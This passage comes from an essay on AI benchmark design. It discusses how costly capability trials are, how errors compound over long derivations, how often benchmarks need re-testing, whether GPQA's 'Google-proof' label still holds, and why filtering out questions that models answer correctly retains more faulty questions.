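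Testing practical skill directly is another option, but it is expensive. A researcher who helped run the laboratory trial wrote for METR that it cost $1.9 million. Among question sets, the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million.

Longer derivations give a solver more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete a 50-step derivation about 61% of the time. A newer model that gets 99.9% of steps right will complete it about 95% of the time, so the question would need about 500 steps to be as hard as before. Experts would have to check those steps too, and they also make mistakes, so this method is likely to become too expensive before the others do.

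A question set will need re-testing as new models are released, whichever method is used. Four leading models came out during the eight-week laboratory trial. The METR post proposes running such trials about every six months and notes that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. A question set could follow a similar schedule, with the model-alone condition repeated after each major release because it needs no participants.

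### What to do with the label

One option is to keep the term "Google-proof" and attach a date. GPQA's non-experts scored 34% in 2023, and later models don't change that result, so "Google-proof in 2023" remains accurate. The date is easy to add, and the dated label preserves a record of what people could do with the web alone. But people may drop the date when they repeat the label, just as they have misreported time limits. They may also assume that "Google" includes the AI answers it now displays.

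Another option is to redefine the term to cover only questions that non-experts fail even with AI tools. This matches how people now search, and a set that met the new definition would identify problems that still require experts in practice. But the label would have to name the model, and might no longer hold after the next release. The new definition would also suit sandwiching poorly, because the set would favour questions the model gets wrong, and researchers would need a stronger model as the assistant. A dated label with separate results for people using AI is easier to defend.

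The most radical proposal is to stop using human validators and keep the questions that the leading models fail. Human validators have to be recruited, and they can get bored or cheat to earn a bonus. Testing with models avoids these problems, and researchers can repeat the test within hours of a new release. The case for this has grown stronger as models have overtaken non-experts. If a model can answer nearly everything that a person with a browser can, the person will probably fail a question that several models fail.

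A model may also fail a question because the question is flawed. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems that remained after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the company still found faults when it later audited 138 of the problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently.

When a filter keeps only the questions a model fails, a better model leaves a larger share of faulty questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong answer key, and a model fails all 50. If it also fails half of the 950 sound questions, the filter keeps 525 questions, of which about 10% are faulty. If it fails only a tenth of the sound ones, the filter keeps 145, of which about 34% are faulty. Model failures are therefore useful for choosing which questions experts should check again, but they don't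 justify keeping a question without that check.
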